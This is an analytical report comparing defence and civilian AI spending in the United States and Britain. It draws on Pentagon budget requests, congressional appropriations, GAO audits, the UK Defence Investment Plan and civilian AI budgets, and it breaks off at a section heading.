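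Stanford HAI divides the European money for 2024 by type of buyer. Government bodies had 62.6%, health 13.9% and education 13.7%, and the rest went to economic affairs, community organisations and "others". Defence has no category of its own. Its share could be up to 62.6% if defence ministries are counted as government bodies, but is at most 3.3% if they are counted under "others". The breakdown combines all the countries, so it gives no separate figure for Britain.

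The original notices often contain the missing information. The MoD's notice for its £17.5 million AI support purchase lists the buyer's main activity as "Defence", and its newer notices for Palantir and the decision framework mark both purchases as subject to special defence and security rules. Since Stanford HAI already works from these notices, it could probably calculate a defence share for many of the contracts.

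## AI in American budgets: requests, appropriations and audits

The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion labelled as AI for fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2027 it asked for $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, and another $54 billion for drones and other autonomous systems. Congress had approved neither of the 2027 requests by early December 2026, and nearly four-fifths of that money depends on a reconciliation law that Congress probably won't pass.

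The Pentagon decides what goes under the heading "AI" in its budget, and the heading has changed a good deal since 2025.

### The Pentagon's figures by fiscal year

| Fiscal year | Requested | What the Pentagon counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.8bn | AI |
| 2025 | $1.8bn | AI |
| 2026 | $13.4bn | Autonomous systems |
| 2027 | $58.5bn | AI and joint command systems |
| 2027 | $54.0bn | Autonomous and remotely operated systems |

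Most of the $13.4 billion requested for 2026, which press reports often call spending on "AI and autonomy", was for unmanned vehicles, including about $9.4 billion for unmanned aircraft. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) describes the $13.4 billion as a request for autonomous systems, alongside $3.1 billion for defences against drones.

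The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) divides the $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems as follows:

| Part of the 2027 request | Amount |
|---|---|
| "Sovereign AI Arsenal" of data centres and chips | $46.0bn |
| Putting AI into weapons, systems and office work | $6.8bn |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network, which connect sensors, commanders and weapons | $2.3bn |
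| AI research and development | $2.2bn |
| Not itemised | $1.2bn |

The summary chapter lists this $58.5 billion under "Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control". The second part of that heading is the Pentagon's name for linking all its forces in one network. A later chapter describes the same money only as investment in AI, so anyone quoting that chapter would unknowingly count spending on a network for directing artillery and missiles as AI spending.

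The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance programme, of which $39.2 billion is for drones and their support and $14.4 billion is for defences against drones. The $54.0 billion total for autonomous systems already includes the $39.2 billion, so adding the two totals would count that amount twice.

The Pentagon also uses the figure $20.6 billion in two ways. In the overview's summary chapter, it covers all counter-drone funding, including the $14.4 billion. In the slides for the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it covers everything outside Drone Dominance, such as the MQ-25 refuelling drone. The slides are probably wrong, because the overview's other figures imply $21.0 billion for that group, and officials gave reporters $21 billion. Either way, drones and counter-drone weapons together total between $74 billion and $75 billion.

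### How much of the growth is relabelling

The rise from $1.8 billion in 2025 to $13.4 billion in 2026 is almost useless as a measure of AI spending, because the Pentagon presented a different category, with its own total for autonomy, made up largely of existing programmes. In the 2027 overview, four of these (the MQ-25, the MQ-4C surveillance drone, the MQ-9 Reaper and the Navy's smaller unmanned ships) account for $5.3 billion of the money enacted for 2026. The Reaper, which has been in service since 2007 and is flown remotely by crews on the ground, belongs under "remotely operated systems" but is a poor example of AI.

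The autonomy request grew from $13.4 billion in 2026 to $54.0 billion in 2027. Drone Dominance accounts for $39.2 billion of the $40.6 billion increase. Without it, the 2027 total would be $14.8 billion, about 10% more than the year before. The request for the four older programmes fell from $5.3 billion to $3.5 billion.

For the AI heading the calculation is less tidy. The request grew by $56.7 billion between 2025 and 2027:

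| Source of the increase | Amount | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI computing | $46.0bn | 81% |
| More for AI research and for putting AI into existing systems | $7.2bn | 13% |
| Joint command systems, which had their own heading in 2025 | $2.3bn | 4% |
| Not itemised | $1.2bn | 2% |

Most of the $46 billion for computing is new money. Defence Blog, a military news site, found that the procurement line for it had no funding in 2025 or 2026. The armed forces previously bought graphics processors (GPUs) from other budget lines, so a little of the $46 billion may replace those purchases.

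The $2.3 billion for joint command systems is clearly a change of category. The $7.2 billion could be new work, relabelled existing work, or both, since "integrating AI into platforms, systems and workflows" could describe many projects. Relabelling explains between 4% and 19% of the increase, with the unitemised $1.2 billion included in the upper estimate.

That range holds only if Congress funds the whole request. Without reconciliation, the amount under the AI heading would fall to about $9.6 billion, $7.8 billion more than in 2025. The joint command systems alone would account for 29% of that increase, and nobody outside the Pentagon could say how much of the rest was new.

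A second distortion is that the Pentagon describes both the computing and the drone money as "multi-year" investment, while the earlier requests covered one year. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the Pentagon until September 2029 to commit the money it provided. If the Pentagon spread the $46 billion over four years in the same way, and the smaller items stayed level, the AI heading would average about $24 billion a year rather than $58.5 billion.

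### Sovereign AI computing

The $46 billion request would pay for mostly government-owned computing. Here "sovereign" mainly means independent of commercial cloud companies, rather than of foreign suppliers. The Pentagon now buys GPUs in separate clusters, which the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls inefficient and unsustainable.

Under the plan, a central core would train models, regional centres next to military commands in the United States and abroad would run them, and small containerised computers would go to units in the field. Some of the money is for sites that contractors would own and operate, and the Pentagon also plans to rent commercial capacity in a surge.

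Other published figures for the same programme are lower. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports a $29.5 billion plan for data centres secure enough for intelligence work and their first chips. Defence Blog's figure of $4.2 billion covers only one procurement line. Both sums are probably parts of the $46 billion, which the Pentagon has spread over several accounts, but it is unclear from the articles whether the $29.5 billion includes the $4.2 billion.

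Civilian agencies may use some of this computing. The Pentagon says it would share the system with the intelligence agencies, and an official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI across the federal government. Spending is usually classified by who pays, so the whole $46 billion counts as defence. That would overstate the defence share if civilian agencies ended up using much of the computing.

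No civilian programme is nearly as large. The National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for academics, has run as a pilot since January 2024. In 2023, a federal task force estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, less than 6% of the Pentagon's request.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon team set up in 2025 to buy and test drones, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027, an increase of more than 24,000%. The group took over from Replicator, a Biden-era plan to field thousands of cheap drones quickly.

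The group's 240-fold increase, to $54.6 billion, would mostly be a change in where the Pentagon keeps the money. Spending on all autonomous and counter-drone systems would grow about 4.5-fold, from $16.5 billion to about $74.6 billion. The $54.6 billion seems to consist of the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance and $1 billion from the ordinary budget. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder" that tests products with companies, and said the services would carry out many of the programmes.

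Nor would all the money buy drones. The Drone Dominance request breaks down like this:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9bn |
| Defences against drones, at more than 250 sites | $14.4bn |
| Logistics for operating drones under attack | $13.5bn |
| Software and controls that let drones work together | $4.5bn |
| Training, exercises and staff | $4.3bn |

The logistics money includes leased sites and thousands of modular containers. Only the $4.5 billion for software and controls is clearly AI, and even that includes ordinary interfaces. The narrow definition would exclude more than 90% of the programme.

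Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, defended funding the group from research accounts because drone designs change within weeks. Sorting budgets by account would therefore show a huge rise in military research, although much of the money would buy equipment. The request for the group is more than twice the Pentagon's science and technology budget, which would fall 8% to $25.7 billion.

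### What Congress had passed by early December 2026

Congress had approved all the funding for fiscal 2026 but only temporary funding for 2027. The 2026 total was $1,009 billion, with $857.6 billion from the annual appropriations and $151.5 billion from the reconciliation law of July 2025.

The sums are much smaller when Congress itself names AI, as it did in that law. It gave $450 million for AI and autonomy in naval shipbuilding, $250 million for Cyber Command's AI work, $124 million for AI at test centres, and $200 million for automation and AI to speed up the Pentagon's financial audits. With two other AI items, these come to about $1.4 billion, which is less than 1% of the law's defence money and much less than Congress gave for drones.

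For 2027, the Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion through ordinary appropriations and $350 billion through reconciliation. (News reports often give $1.15 trillion and a total of $1.5 trillion, because they include defence work outside the Pentagon, mainly on nuclear weapons at the Energy Department.) The AI and drone requests depend heavily on the second route:

| 2027 request | Total | From reconciliation | Share from reconciliation |
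|---|---|---|---|
| AI and joint command systems | $58.5bn | $48.9bn | 84% |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0bn | $39.2bn | 73% |
| Both | $112.5bn | $88.1bn | 78% |

The $48.9 billion consists of the sovereign computing, $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for the Pace-Setting Projects in the Pentagon's January strategy. The last two are presumably part of the $58.5 billion, though the Pentagon does not say so. The $500 million is the first published figure for the projects, but it excludes whatever they already receive.

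Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget law by simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. Both chambers must first adopt a budget resolution that allows it. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, reports that the House adopted one by two votes, with $60 billion for defence, after Republicans unveiled the plan in July. The Senate did not vote on a resolution before the November midterm elections. If the House version had become law and divided the money in the same proportions as the Pentagon's plan, sovereign computing would have received about $8 billion rather than $46 billion.

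Democrats won control of Congress in those elections and take over in January. On 12 November President Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the whole $350 billion before then, and Hegseth made the same appeal that week. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, considers the full request unlikely to pass and says some Pentagon officials were already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, also says a reconciliation bill is probably no longer an option.

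Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said later in November that Congress had run out of time for it. He expected a final defence total closer to $1 trillion, according to *Coons* (Beinart, 2026). That would be about the same as in 2026 and leave no obvious room for tens of billions of dollars of new computing.

Congress had also not finished the 12 ordinary annual spending bills by 30 November (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A stopgap law that the House cleared on 1 September runs to 11 December (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), and senators expected another stopgap until February or March (Trapnell 2026).

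A stopgap continues the previous year's funding and normally bars new programmes. Sovereign AI computing had no funding in 2026, so it gets none. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would get roughly $45 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December, unless Congress made an exception. The White House wants to add defence money to the next stopgap, including funds for the Golden Dome missile shield.

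The committees' bills are a better guide to what Congress may provide. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) totaled $1.072 trillion and included $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to Traders Union's *House Appropriations Committee releases FY27 defense spending bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* adds $3 billion for the group's work, spread across the services. That $3 billion is much more than the group had in 2026, but only about 5% of the $54.6 billion request.

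The Senate committee also moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into its ordinary bill, because it wanted steadier funding. The items it lists as moved include $9.4 billion for Golden Dome and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. Munitions probably make up most of the rest, so little of the $46 billion for AI computing is likely to have been moved.

Lawmakers have proposed small changes to the ordinary weapons request by comparison. For a selection of weapon systems that the Congressional Research Service (2026) examined, the House proposed authorizing $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon requested, and the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed authorizing the amount requested. The House Appropriations Committee proposed providing $3.2 billion less. Congress had not passed the authorization act by early September.

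### Civilian AI budgets

The closest civilian equivalent of the Pentagon's AI total comes from a yearly supplement to the president's budget, in which the government's programme for networking and computing research lists AI research by agency. The 2025 supplement put the request at about $3.3 billion, of which roughly $2 billion was for AI research and the rest for work in other fields that relies on AI. The main civilian funders are the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department.

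The supplement leaves out classified work by defence and intelligence agencies. It is a reasonable measure of government spending on AI research, but it omits spending on the use of AI, such as the software that civilian agencies buy to run hospitals, tax offices and benefits.

For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion while keeping its AI funding at around $655 million. A count of AI funding alone would have shown stable civilian support for AI, even though NSF's funding for other subjects, including some that AI researchers depend on, would have fallen by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut and gave the agency $8.75 billion in January 2026.

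The Energy Department's main AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order directed the department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform, with automated laboratories that could run experiments suggested by AI. The order provided no funding. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for related work, including new scientific models, robotics in its laboratories and a shared computing service for scientists. The 2025 reconciliation law had already provided $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI.

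Genesis is hard to classify as either civilian or defence spending. The Energy Department is civilian, and most of the mission's stated goals concern energy and basic science. But the department also builds the country's nuclear warheads, and three of its 17 national laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design them. The order lists national security among the mission's purposes. All of Genesis counts as civilian if spending is sorted by department. Sorting by use would move some of it to defence, but the published figures are too general to work out how much.

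Even if all of the $320 million that the Energy Department announced is civilian, the Pentagon's request for AI computing is more than 140 times that amount. Mesa points out that the $350 billion reconciliation package is more than three times the whole discretionary request for the Department of Health and Human Services, which awards more AI grant money than any other department.

### The defence share of the 2027 request

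No official source gives military and civilian AI budgets for 2027 on the same definition. Any estimate therefore needs a civilian figure from another source, and the most complete is Stanford HAI's count of obligations in 2024. Without the Pentagon's share, that count comes to about $5.1 billion in civilian grants and contracts.

The narrow definition of defence AI spending covers $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing systems and $2.2 billion for research. The broad definition adds computing, command networks and drones, for a total of $112.5 billion. Nobody has published a broad civilian figure, so the table uses twice the narrow civilian figure.

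| Fiscal 2027, $ billions | Defence | Civilian | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, full request | 9.0 | 5.1 | 64% |
| Narrow, without reconciliation | 6.1 | 5.1 | 54% |
| Broad, full request | 112.5 | 10.2 | 92% |
| Broad, without reconciliation | 24.4 | 10.2 | 71% |

These estimates are rough because they compare what the Pentagon requested for 2027 with what civilian departments committed in 2024. The estimate based on the full broad request is the least sensitive to this mismatch. If civilian spending were twice as high, at about $20 billion, that estimate of the defence share would still be 85%, but the estimate without reconciliation would fall from 71% to 54%.

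The choice of civilian source matters more for the narrow estimate. Using the $3.3 billion civilian figure from the federal research supplement would raise the narrow estimate of the defence share from 64% to 73%, while removing some relabelled projects from the Pentagon budget would lower it.

Applying the same method to the Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request for 2024 gives a defence share of 26%, whereas Stanford HAI's award records for that year give 12%. The second figure is lower because the records include only $712 million of defence money, about 40% of the Pentagon's request. Government laboratories, classified work and software inside larger contracts probably account for much of the rest. The award records therefore understate military AI spending, even counting only what the Pentagon labels as AI, and so understate the defence share.

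### Why the Pentagon could not count its AI projects

The Pentagon has had trouble compiling a full list of its AI projects, let alone their cost. Congress asked for an inventory, and by April 2021 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, had identified 685 projects. GAO reviewed the inventory in *DOD Should Improve Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance* (2022) and found it incomplete.

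The centre had started with unclassified projects that the Pentagon funded from research and procurement accounts, leaving all classified projects and those funded from operating accounts for later phases. GAO accepted that officials intended to fill these gaps but found they had no overall plan with milestones for doing so, and recommended that they write one.

Leaving out operating accounts matters because they often pay for software subscriptions, which is how office workers and soldiers now get most of their commercial AI. An inventory built only from research and procurement budgets would include an experimental drone but could miss a chatbot with three million potential users.

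The structure of the budget adds to the difficulty because an AI component rarely has a line of its own. Each programme manager has to decide whether a project counts as AI and, if asked for a cost, how much of the project to include, and two managers could reasonably give different answers.

Staff costs are missing too. In a December 2023 review, GAO found that the Pentagon had not defined its AI workforce or identified who belonged to it. Without that information, nobody can separate the salaries of people working on AI from the rest of the payroll.

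The Pentagon's numbers had not become much clearer by 2026. The list that GAO used for its latest audit of AI purchases had more than 200 activities, less than a third of the 685 in the earlier inventory. Military use of AI is very unlikely to have shrunk that much in five years. The Pentagon may have grouped small projects together or applied a stricter test for inclusion, but outsiders cannot check which because the newer list is classified.

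## AI in British spending plans

Between April 2026 and March 2030 the British government plans to spend £300 million on military programmes labelled as AI and about £2.7 billion on civilian AI, which makes the defence share 10%. The share rises to about 44% if the military figure includes the MoD's new targeting network, which relies on AI, and to about 72% if it also includes drones.

These figures are plans, firmer than an American budget request but less binding than an appropriation. A British spending review sets limits on each department's budget for several years, and Parliament then votes the money one year at a time, almost always as ministers propose. The MoD can move money within its limit. It describes its programme figures as indicative and says it may defer, rescope or cancel any project.

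### The four AI programmes

The UK government's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) sets out how the MoD will spend £298 billion over four years. Only four of its programmes have AI as their main purpose.

| Programme | Four-year budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery) | £100m | Getting AI to combat units quickly |
| Project FRONTIER and related work | £100m | Decision-support software at all levels of secrecy, and preparation for much more capable AI |
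| Land AI command and control | £80m | Applications that help army commanders decide faster |
| AI for underwater dominance | £20m | Handling the large volumes of data from underwater surveillance |

Taskforce RAID reports directly to the head of the armed forces. It works in sprints of six to nine months on military planning, drone swarms, merging intelligence from many sources, and operating while an enemy jams signals. The government also calls it the MoD's "AI investment fund", though £25 million a year is small for a department that spends about £74 billion.

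The four programmes make up 0.1% of the plan. They average £75 million a year, slightly less than the roughly £80 million a year that the MoD has agreed to pay Palantir for data software. The Palantir money must therefore come from another heading, most likely the targeting network or general computing. The narrow British figure leaves out the MoD's largest known purchase of AI-related software, so it is better read as a total for new initiatives than as a measure of military AI spending.

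Announcements can also label spending as AI when the plan does not. *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (2026), a press release from the Prime Minister's Office, describes a £500 million fund for "investments in AI and workforce transformation". The same fund evidently appears in the plan as money for redundancy payments, breaking contracts, simpler processes and modern systems, with no mention of AI. The plan's first chapter gives the amount as a one-off £500 million, but its last chapter gives it as £500 million a year. Counting the fund as AI would raise the defence share from 10% to about 23%.

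### The Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web, with a budget of £1.8 billion, is the largest AI-dependent programme that isn't a weapon. It is meant to connect sensors such as drones and satellites to the people who choose targets, and those people to whatever ship, aircraft or gun is best placed to strike. AI would help sort the data and shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it.

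It is unclear how much of the £1.8 billion pays for AI. The government lists £740 million of investment in the web, including image analysis, mapping, a secret-level cloud service, and more reliable position and timing signals. Image analysis now depends heavily on AI, but timing signals don't, even if AI systems use them. A first version of the cloud service was due later in 2026.

A separate £5.5 billion goes to the Digital Backbone, the networks and computing that carry everything from targeting data to office email. Read strictly, the broad definition includes some of this spending. The calculations below exclude all of it because most of it would be needed even without AI.

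### The £5 billion for drones

The government says it will spend "over £5bn" on autonomous systems in the four years. The items with a published price add up to about £4.8 billion, and the largest are these:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hybrid Navy fleet | £1.3bn |
| Autonomous minehunting | £1.1bn |
| Cheap expendable drones and weapons for land forces | £400m |
| Project CORVUS surveillance drones | £310m |
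| Uncrewed Systems Centre | £310m |
| Jet drones that fly alongside fighters | £300m |
| Drones for aircraft carriers | Almost £250m |
| Autonomous systems for seabed warfare | £230m |
| Armed drones that fly alongside Apache helicopters | £220m |

Not all of this money is for drones, let alone AI. The £1.3 billion also covers early work on the Common Combat Vessel, a new class of crewed warship that will eventually be part of the Hybrid Navy. The money for land forces also buys weapons. Some of the uncrewed vehicles, particularly the jet drones, will need a good deal of AI, while others will probably have a human operator for most of each mission. The plan doesn't separate the two groups.

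The government also changes what it counts between chapters. The £310 million for Project CORVUS is new money, while the £450 million in the army's chapter is the full four-year budget. Autonomous minehunting is £1.1 billion in the list of drones and £1.3 billion in the navy's chapter. Using the higher figure in both cases would add £340 million to the drone total for the same drones.

### The 10% target for new technology

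The government says the plan meets the target of spending 10% of the equipment budget on novel technologies in all four years. Its breakdown of that spending is the only official British figure with a category for AI, which it combines with autonomy.

| £ million | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and autonomy | 380 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Uncrewed systems | 330 | 340 | 220 | 160 |
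| Novel weapons | 280 | 330 | 350 | 350 |
| Cyber and space | 180 | 300 | 340 | 390 |
| Other | 910 | 890 | 980 | 1,100 |
| Share of equipment procurement | 12% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

Spending on "AI and autonomy" comes to about £3.6 billion over the four years, twelve times the budget of the four named AI programmes. Annual spending more than triples between the first year and the last, while spending on "uncrewed systems" halves. Yet the plan promises Britain's largest ever investment in drones, so the MoD has probably put most of its newer drones under "AI and autonomy", and the £3.6 billion probably covers smart drones more than software.

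Meeting the target also depends on "Other", the largest category in the first two years. Without it, novel technology would be about 7% of equipment procurement in 2026/27 and 8% in 2027/28, and would reach 10% only from 2028/29. "Other" presumably includes quantum technology, which the government names as a novel technology but does not list separately. Until the MoD says what else the category includes, outsiders can't tell whether it is meeting the target with new technology or by defining novel technology broadly.

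Some of the money goes through UK Defence Innovation, an agency that the MoD launched in July 2025 to bring commercial technology into the forces. It has a protected budget of £400 million a year, or £1.6 billion over the plan, and works mainly with start-ups, smaller firms and universities. Its priorities include AI, quantum technology and robotics. The government says the agency's work includes AI for several programmes that also have their own budgets, among them the jet drones and the Hybrid Navy. Adding the £1.6 billion to the drone figure could count some projects twice, so the calculations below exclude it.

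### The Defence Committee's criticism

In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee reported on an inquiry into the MoD's AI capacity and expertise. It concluded that Britain had the potential for a strong defence AI industry but currently had an underdeveloped one, and that the MoD's practice fell well short of its rhetoric. The MPs wanted the ministry to stop treating AI as a novelty, to find the gaps in its digital infrastructure, data and skills, and to become easier for smaller firms from outside the defence industry to work with.

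The government's fullest financial response came almost a year and a half later, in the investment plan. The plan accepts the committee's point about infrastructure, calling computing power a "critical limiting factor", and allocates £420 million to better connections and systems for the Digital Backbone. It supports small and medium-sized companies through UK Defence Innovation and a promise to spend an extra £2.5 billion with them by 2028, though that money covers every kind of product, not just AI.

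The government's answer on skills is weaker. It intends to develop the Defence AI Centre, the MoD's specialist AI unit, into a permanent centre for delivering AI, and has set up a group of outside AI experts to advise it. Neither has a published budget. The government also promises a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", with action plans from each part of the ministry. A replacement for the existing Defence AI Strategy is overdue, since it dates from 2022, before ChatGPT, but a new document doesn't resolve the committee's complaint about the gap between documents and practice.

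AI has spread furthest in office work. At least 20,000 MoD users have AI tools in their ordinary software, and the Strategic Defence Review recommends that the ministry automate a fifth of its personnel, finance and commercial work by July 2028. The MoD expects digital changes of all kinds to save £200 million over the four years, which is two-thirds of what it will spend on the four named AI programmes.

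### Civilian AI money

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the 2025 Spending Review gave the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) £2 billion to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan in full. This is the main civilian figure for AI spending. The money is for 2026/27 to 2029/30, according to Wired-Gov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), so it covers the same years as the defence plan.

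Three items account for most of the more than £2 billion that the British government plans to invest in AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), puts spending on public computing at about £1 billion. This money is meant to provide at least a twentyfold increase in the computing capacity that researchers and start-ups can use free or cheaply. Up to £500 million goes to the Sovereign AI Unit, and £240 million to the AI Security Institute.

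The UK government's later progress review, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, gives the same £2 billion figure as the commitment to computing alone and mentions the Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million separately. One possible explanation is a new national supercomputer, for which the Spending Review provided up to £750 million. Adding this to the £1 billion for other public computing gives £1.75 billion, which could well have been rounded up to £2 billion. If so, the civilian total would be about £2.75 billion instead of £2 billion.

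The Sovereign AI Unit invests in British AI companies, builds up data, computing and talent, and tries to attract leading foreign laboratories, according to the industry body techUK in *New package puts AI at the heart of national renewal package*. The government has also offered to be the first customer for British start-ups that make AI chips and other hardware, and has set aside £100 million for the purchases. Equity stakes are an unusual form of spending because the government may recover its money or make a profit. Defence spending on AI includes little that is comparable, so counting a £1 million shareholding and a £1 million drone as equal spending somewhat overstates the civilian total.

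Some of this spending begins slowly. DSIT's (2026) estimate for 2026/27 includes £49.8 million for Sovereign AI investments, about a tenth of the unit's maximum. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has £240 million for large-scale computing. The AI Security Institute has £60 million, 13% less than the year before. An earlier budget outline from DSIT (2025) kept the institute at £60 million every year until 2029/30, enough only to maintain its existing work.

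The Autumn Budget of 28 October 2026 changed that. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, puts its AI money at more than £700 million. The larger items appear in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026):

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats | £165m |
| AI Security Institute | £120m |
| Centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70m |
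| AI for national cyber defence | £60m |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m |

The extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute is half as large as its original four-year budget. The Treasury did not give periods for most of these sums, and some may overlap with £115 million that the government had announced in June for defences against AI threats, since both packages include biosecurity. (The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in free use of AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is not government money and does not count here.)

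Most of the new civilian money is for security. The first four items in the table total £415 million, and their stated purposes are protection against biological attack, cyber-attack and dangerous AI. All of this counts as civilian under the rule that spending belongs to whoever pays. Counting it as defence instead would raise the narrow defence share from 10% to 24%. The case for keeping it as civilian is fairly strong, because a laboratory looking for new pathogens serves hospitals at least as much as the armed forces.

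### The defence share, from narrow to broad

The civilian total here, £2.7 billion, combines £2 billion from the Spending Review and £700 million from the Autumn Budget. The last column doubles that total, as the American calculation did, to allow for civilian systems that depend on AI.

| Military spending counted, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Defence | Share, civilian £2.7bn | Share, civilian £5.4bn |
|---|---|---|---|
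| Four named AI programmes | £0.3bn | 10% | – |
| Those and the Digital Targeting Web | £2.1bn | 44% | 28% |
| Those, the web and drones | £7.1bn | 72% | 57% |
| The MoD's "AI and autonomy" category | £3.6bn | 57% | 40% |

The rows partly overlap. The plan has a chapter on AI but no AI line in its spending summary, so the £300 million must be under other headings or left out of the summary. Some of it may be in the digital chapter. That chapter totals £7.5 billion, but the targeting web and the Digital Backbone come to only £7.3 billion, a gap too big for rounding. Taskforce RAID and Project FRONTIER, at £200 million together, would fill the gap exactly, but the government doesn't say they are included.

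If that is right, those two programmes are separate from the targeting web and can be added to it without double counting. The £80 million for army command software is less certain to be separate, because it could be part of Project ASGARD, the army's £370 million system for finding and striking targets. It is also unclear whether ASGARD falls within the £5 billion for autonomous systems, because the defence secretary's foreword includes it but the detailed list of those systems does not. The Uncrewed Systems Centre, which is on the list, also supports the targeting web and might draw on the same budget.

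Double counting would change the result little. If all of the £300 million for named AI programmes and the £310 million for the Uncrewed Systems Centre were already included in other figures, the broad military total would fall from £7.1 billion to £6.5 billion, and the defence share from 72% to 71%. Doubling the civilian figure would lower the share by 15 points. The civilian figure is the weak part of the estimate, because nobody has added up spending on AI-dependent systems such as the new supercomputer and the software that hospitals and tax offices use.

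The civilian total also leaves out ordinary research grants. UKRI plans to spend £38.6 billion over the four years, and AI projects can win money from its general funds that is not counted in the £2 billion. If, for illustration, 3% of UKRI's budget went to AI research outside the action plan, the civilian total would rise by about £1.2 billion and the narrow defence share would fall to 7%. The MoD has its own £2.1 billion research budget for science and technology, and an unknown part of it is for AI.

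In 2026/27, the civilian budget lines for computing, Sovereign AI and the AI Security Institute come to about £350 million, and the MoD's "AI and autonomy" category is £380 million. As a rough check on the four-year figure of 57%, the MoD's share for that year would be 52%. The civilian lines leave out some programmes, including AI tools for public services, but they include UKRI computing used by climate scientists and chemists as well as AI researchers.

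On the narrow definition, the defence share is 10% in Britain and 64% in the American budget request, but the American figures count more spending as AI. Three-quarters of the Pentagon's narrow figure pays for putting AI into existing weapons, systems and office work. The British plan spreads the equivalent spending across its chapters on ships, land forces and aircraft. The American civilian figure also includes grants. On the broad definition the two countries are closer, at 57% to 72% in Britain and 71% to 92% in the United States.

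### How the government paid for the plan

The investment plan gave the MoD £15 billion more over four years than the 2025 Spending Review had. Most of that comes from other departments' capital budgets, which fund buildings, equipment and research.

| Source | Four-year amount |
|---|---|
| 1% off departments' capital budgets | About £4bn |
| Further cuts at the energy department | £2bn |
| Further cuts to roads | Up to £0.7bn |
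| Asset sales and Treasury support | About £3.6bn |
| Left to the Autumn Budget | £4.7bn |

The UK Defence Journal's *Treasury sets out how defence boost is to be funded* gives the size of the energy and roads cuts and the £4.7 billion gap. Yearly averages in the accountancy body ICAEW's *Chart of the week defence investment plan* give almost the same totals. For the fourth row of the breakdown, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute, estimates £0.9 billion a year in *Initial response to the Defence Investment Plan*. The IFS found this part of the funding unclear and suspected that some of it was money the MoD had moved from one of its own budgets to another.

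Accounts differ slightly on which departments had to contribute. The UK government's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* said all departments had been asked for 1%, starting in 2026/27, with more from energy and roads. Civil Service World's *Defence Investment Plan largely funded by reallocating departments’ capital budgets* (2026) reported at least 1% from every department, whereas the IFS wrote of "most non-defence departments". The oral statement also said that day-to-day spending on public services was protected. That is true of the budgets as announced, but research and computing are capital spending, so most government money for AI was not protected.

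By the time of the Autumn Budget, Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and John Healey, a former defence secretary, was chancellor. *The Budget* (Coe, 2026), an analysis for the news service Research Agenda, quotes the government's decision to fund the £4.7 billion through "reprioritisation of capital budgets", mainly by cutting departments' capital by another 1% in each year from 2027/28 to 2029/30. This second cut raises £3 billion, and the quoted passage gives no source for the other £1.7 billion. Departments lose 1% of their planned capital in 2026/27 and 2% in each of the next three years.

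Even with the extra £15 billion, the MoD's plan may not be fully affordable. At a parliamentary hearing, an MP asked ministers about a widely reported £28 billion gap in the defence budget that predated the plan. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, did not recognise the precise figures. The plan also relies on £10.7 billion of efficiency savings, of which the MoD classes £8.4 billion as at a lower stage of development. If those savings are not achieved, the ministry will have to cut or delay some spending, and small new programmes without signed contracts are usually easier to delay than submarine programmes.

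### Whether science and AI lost money

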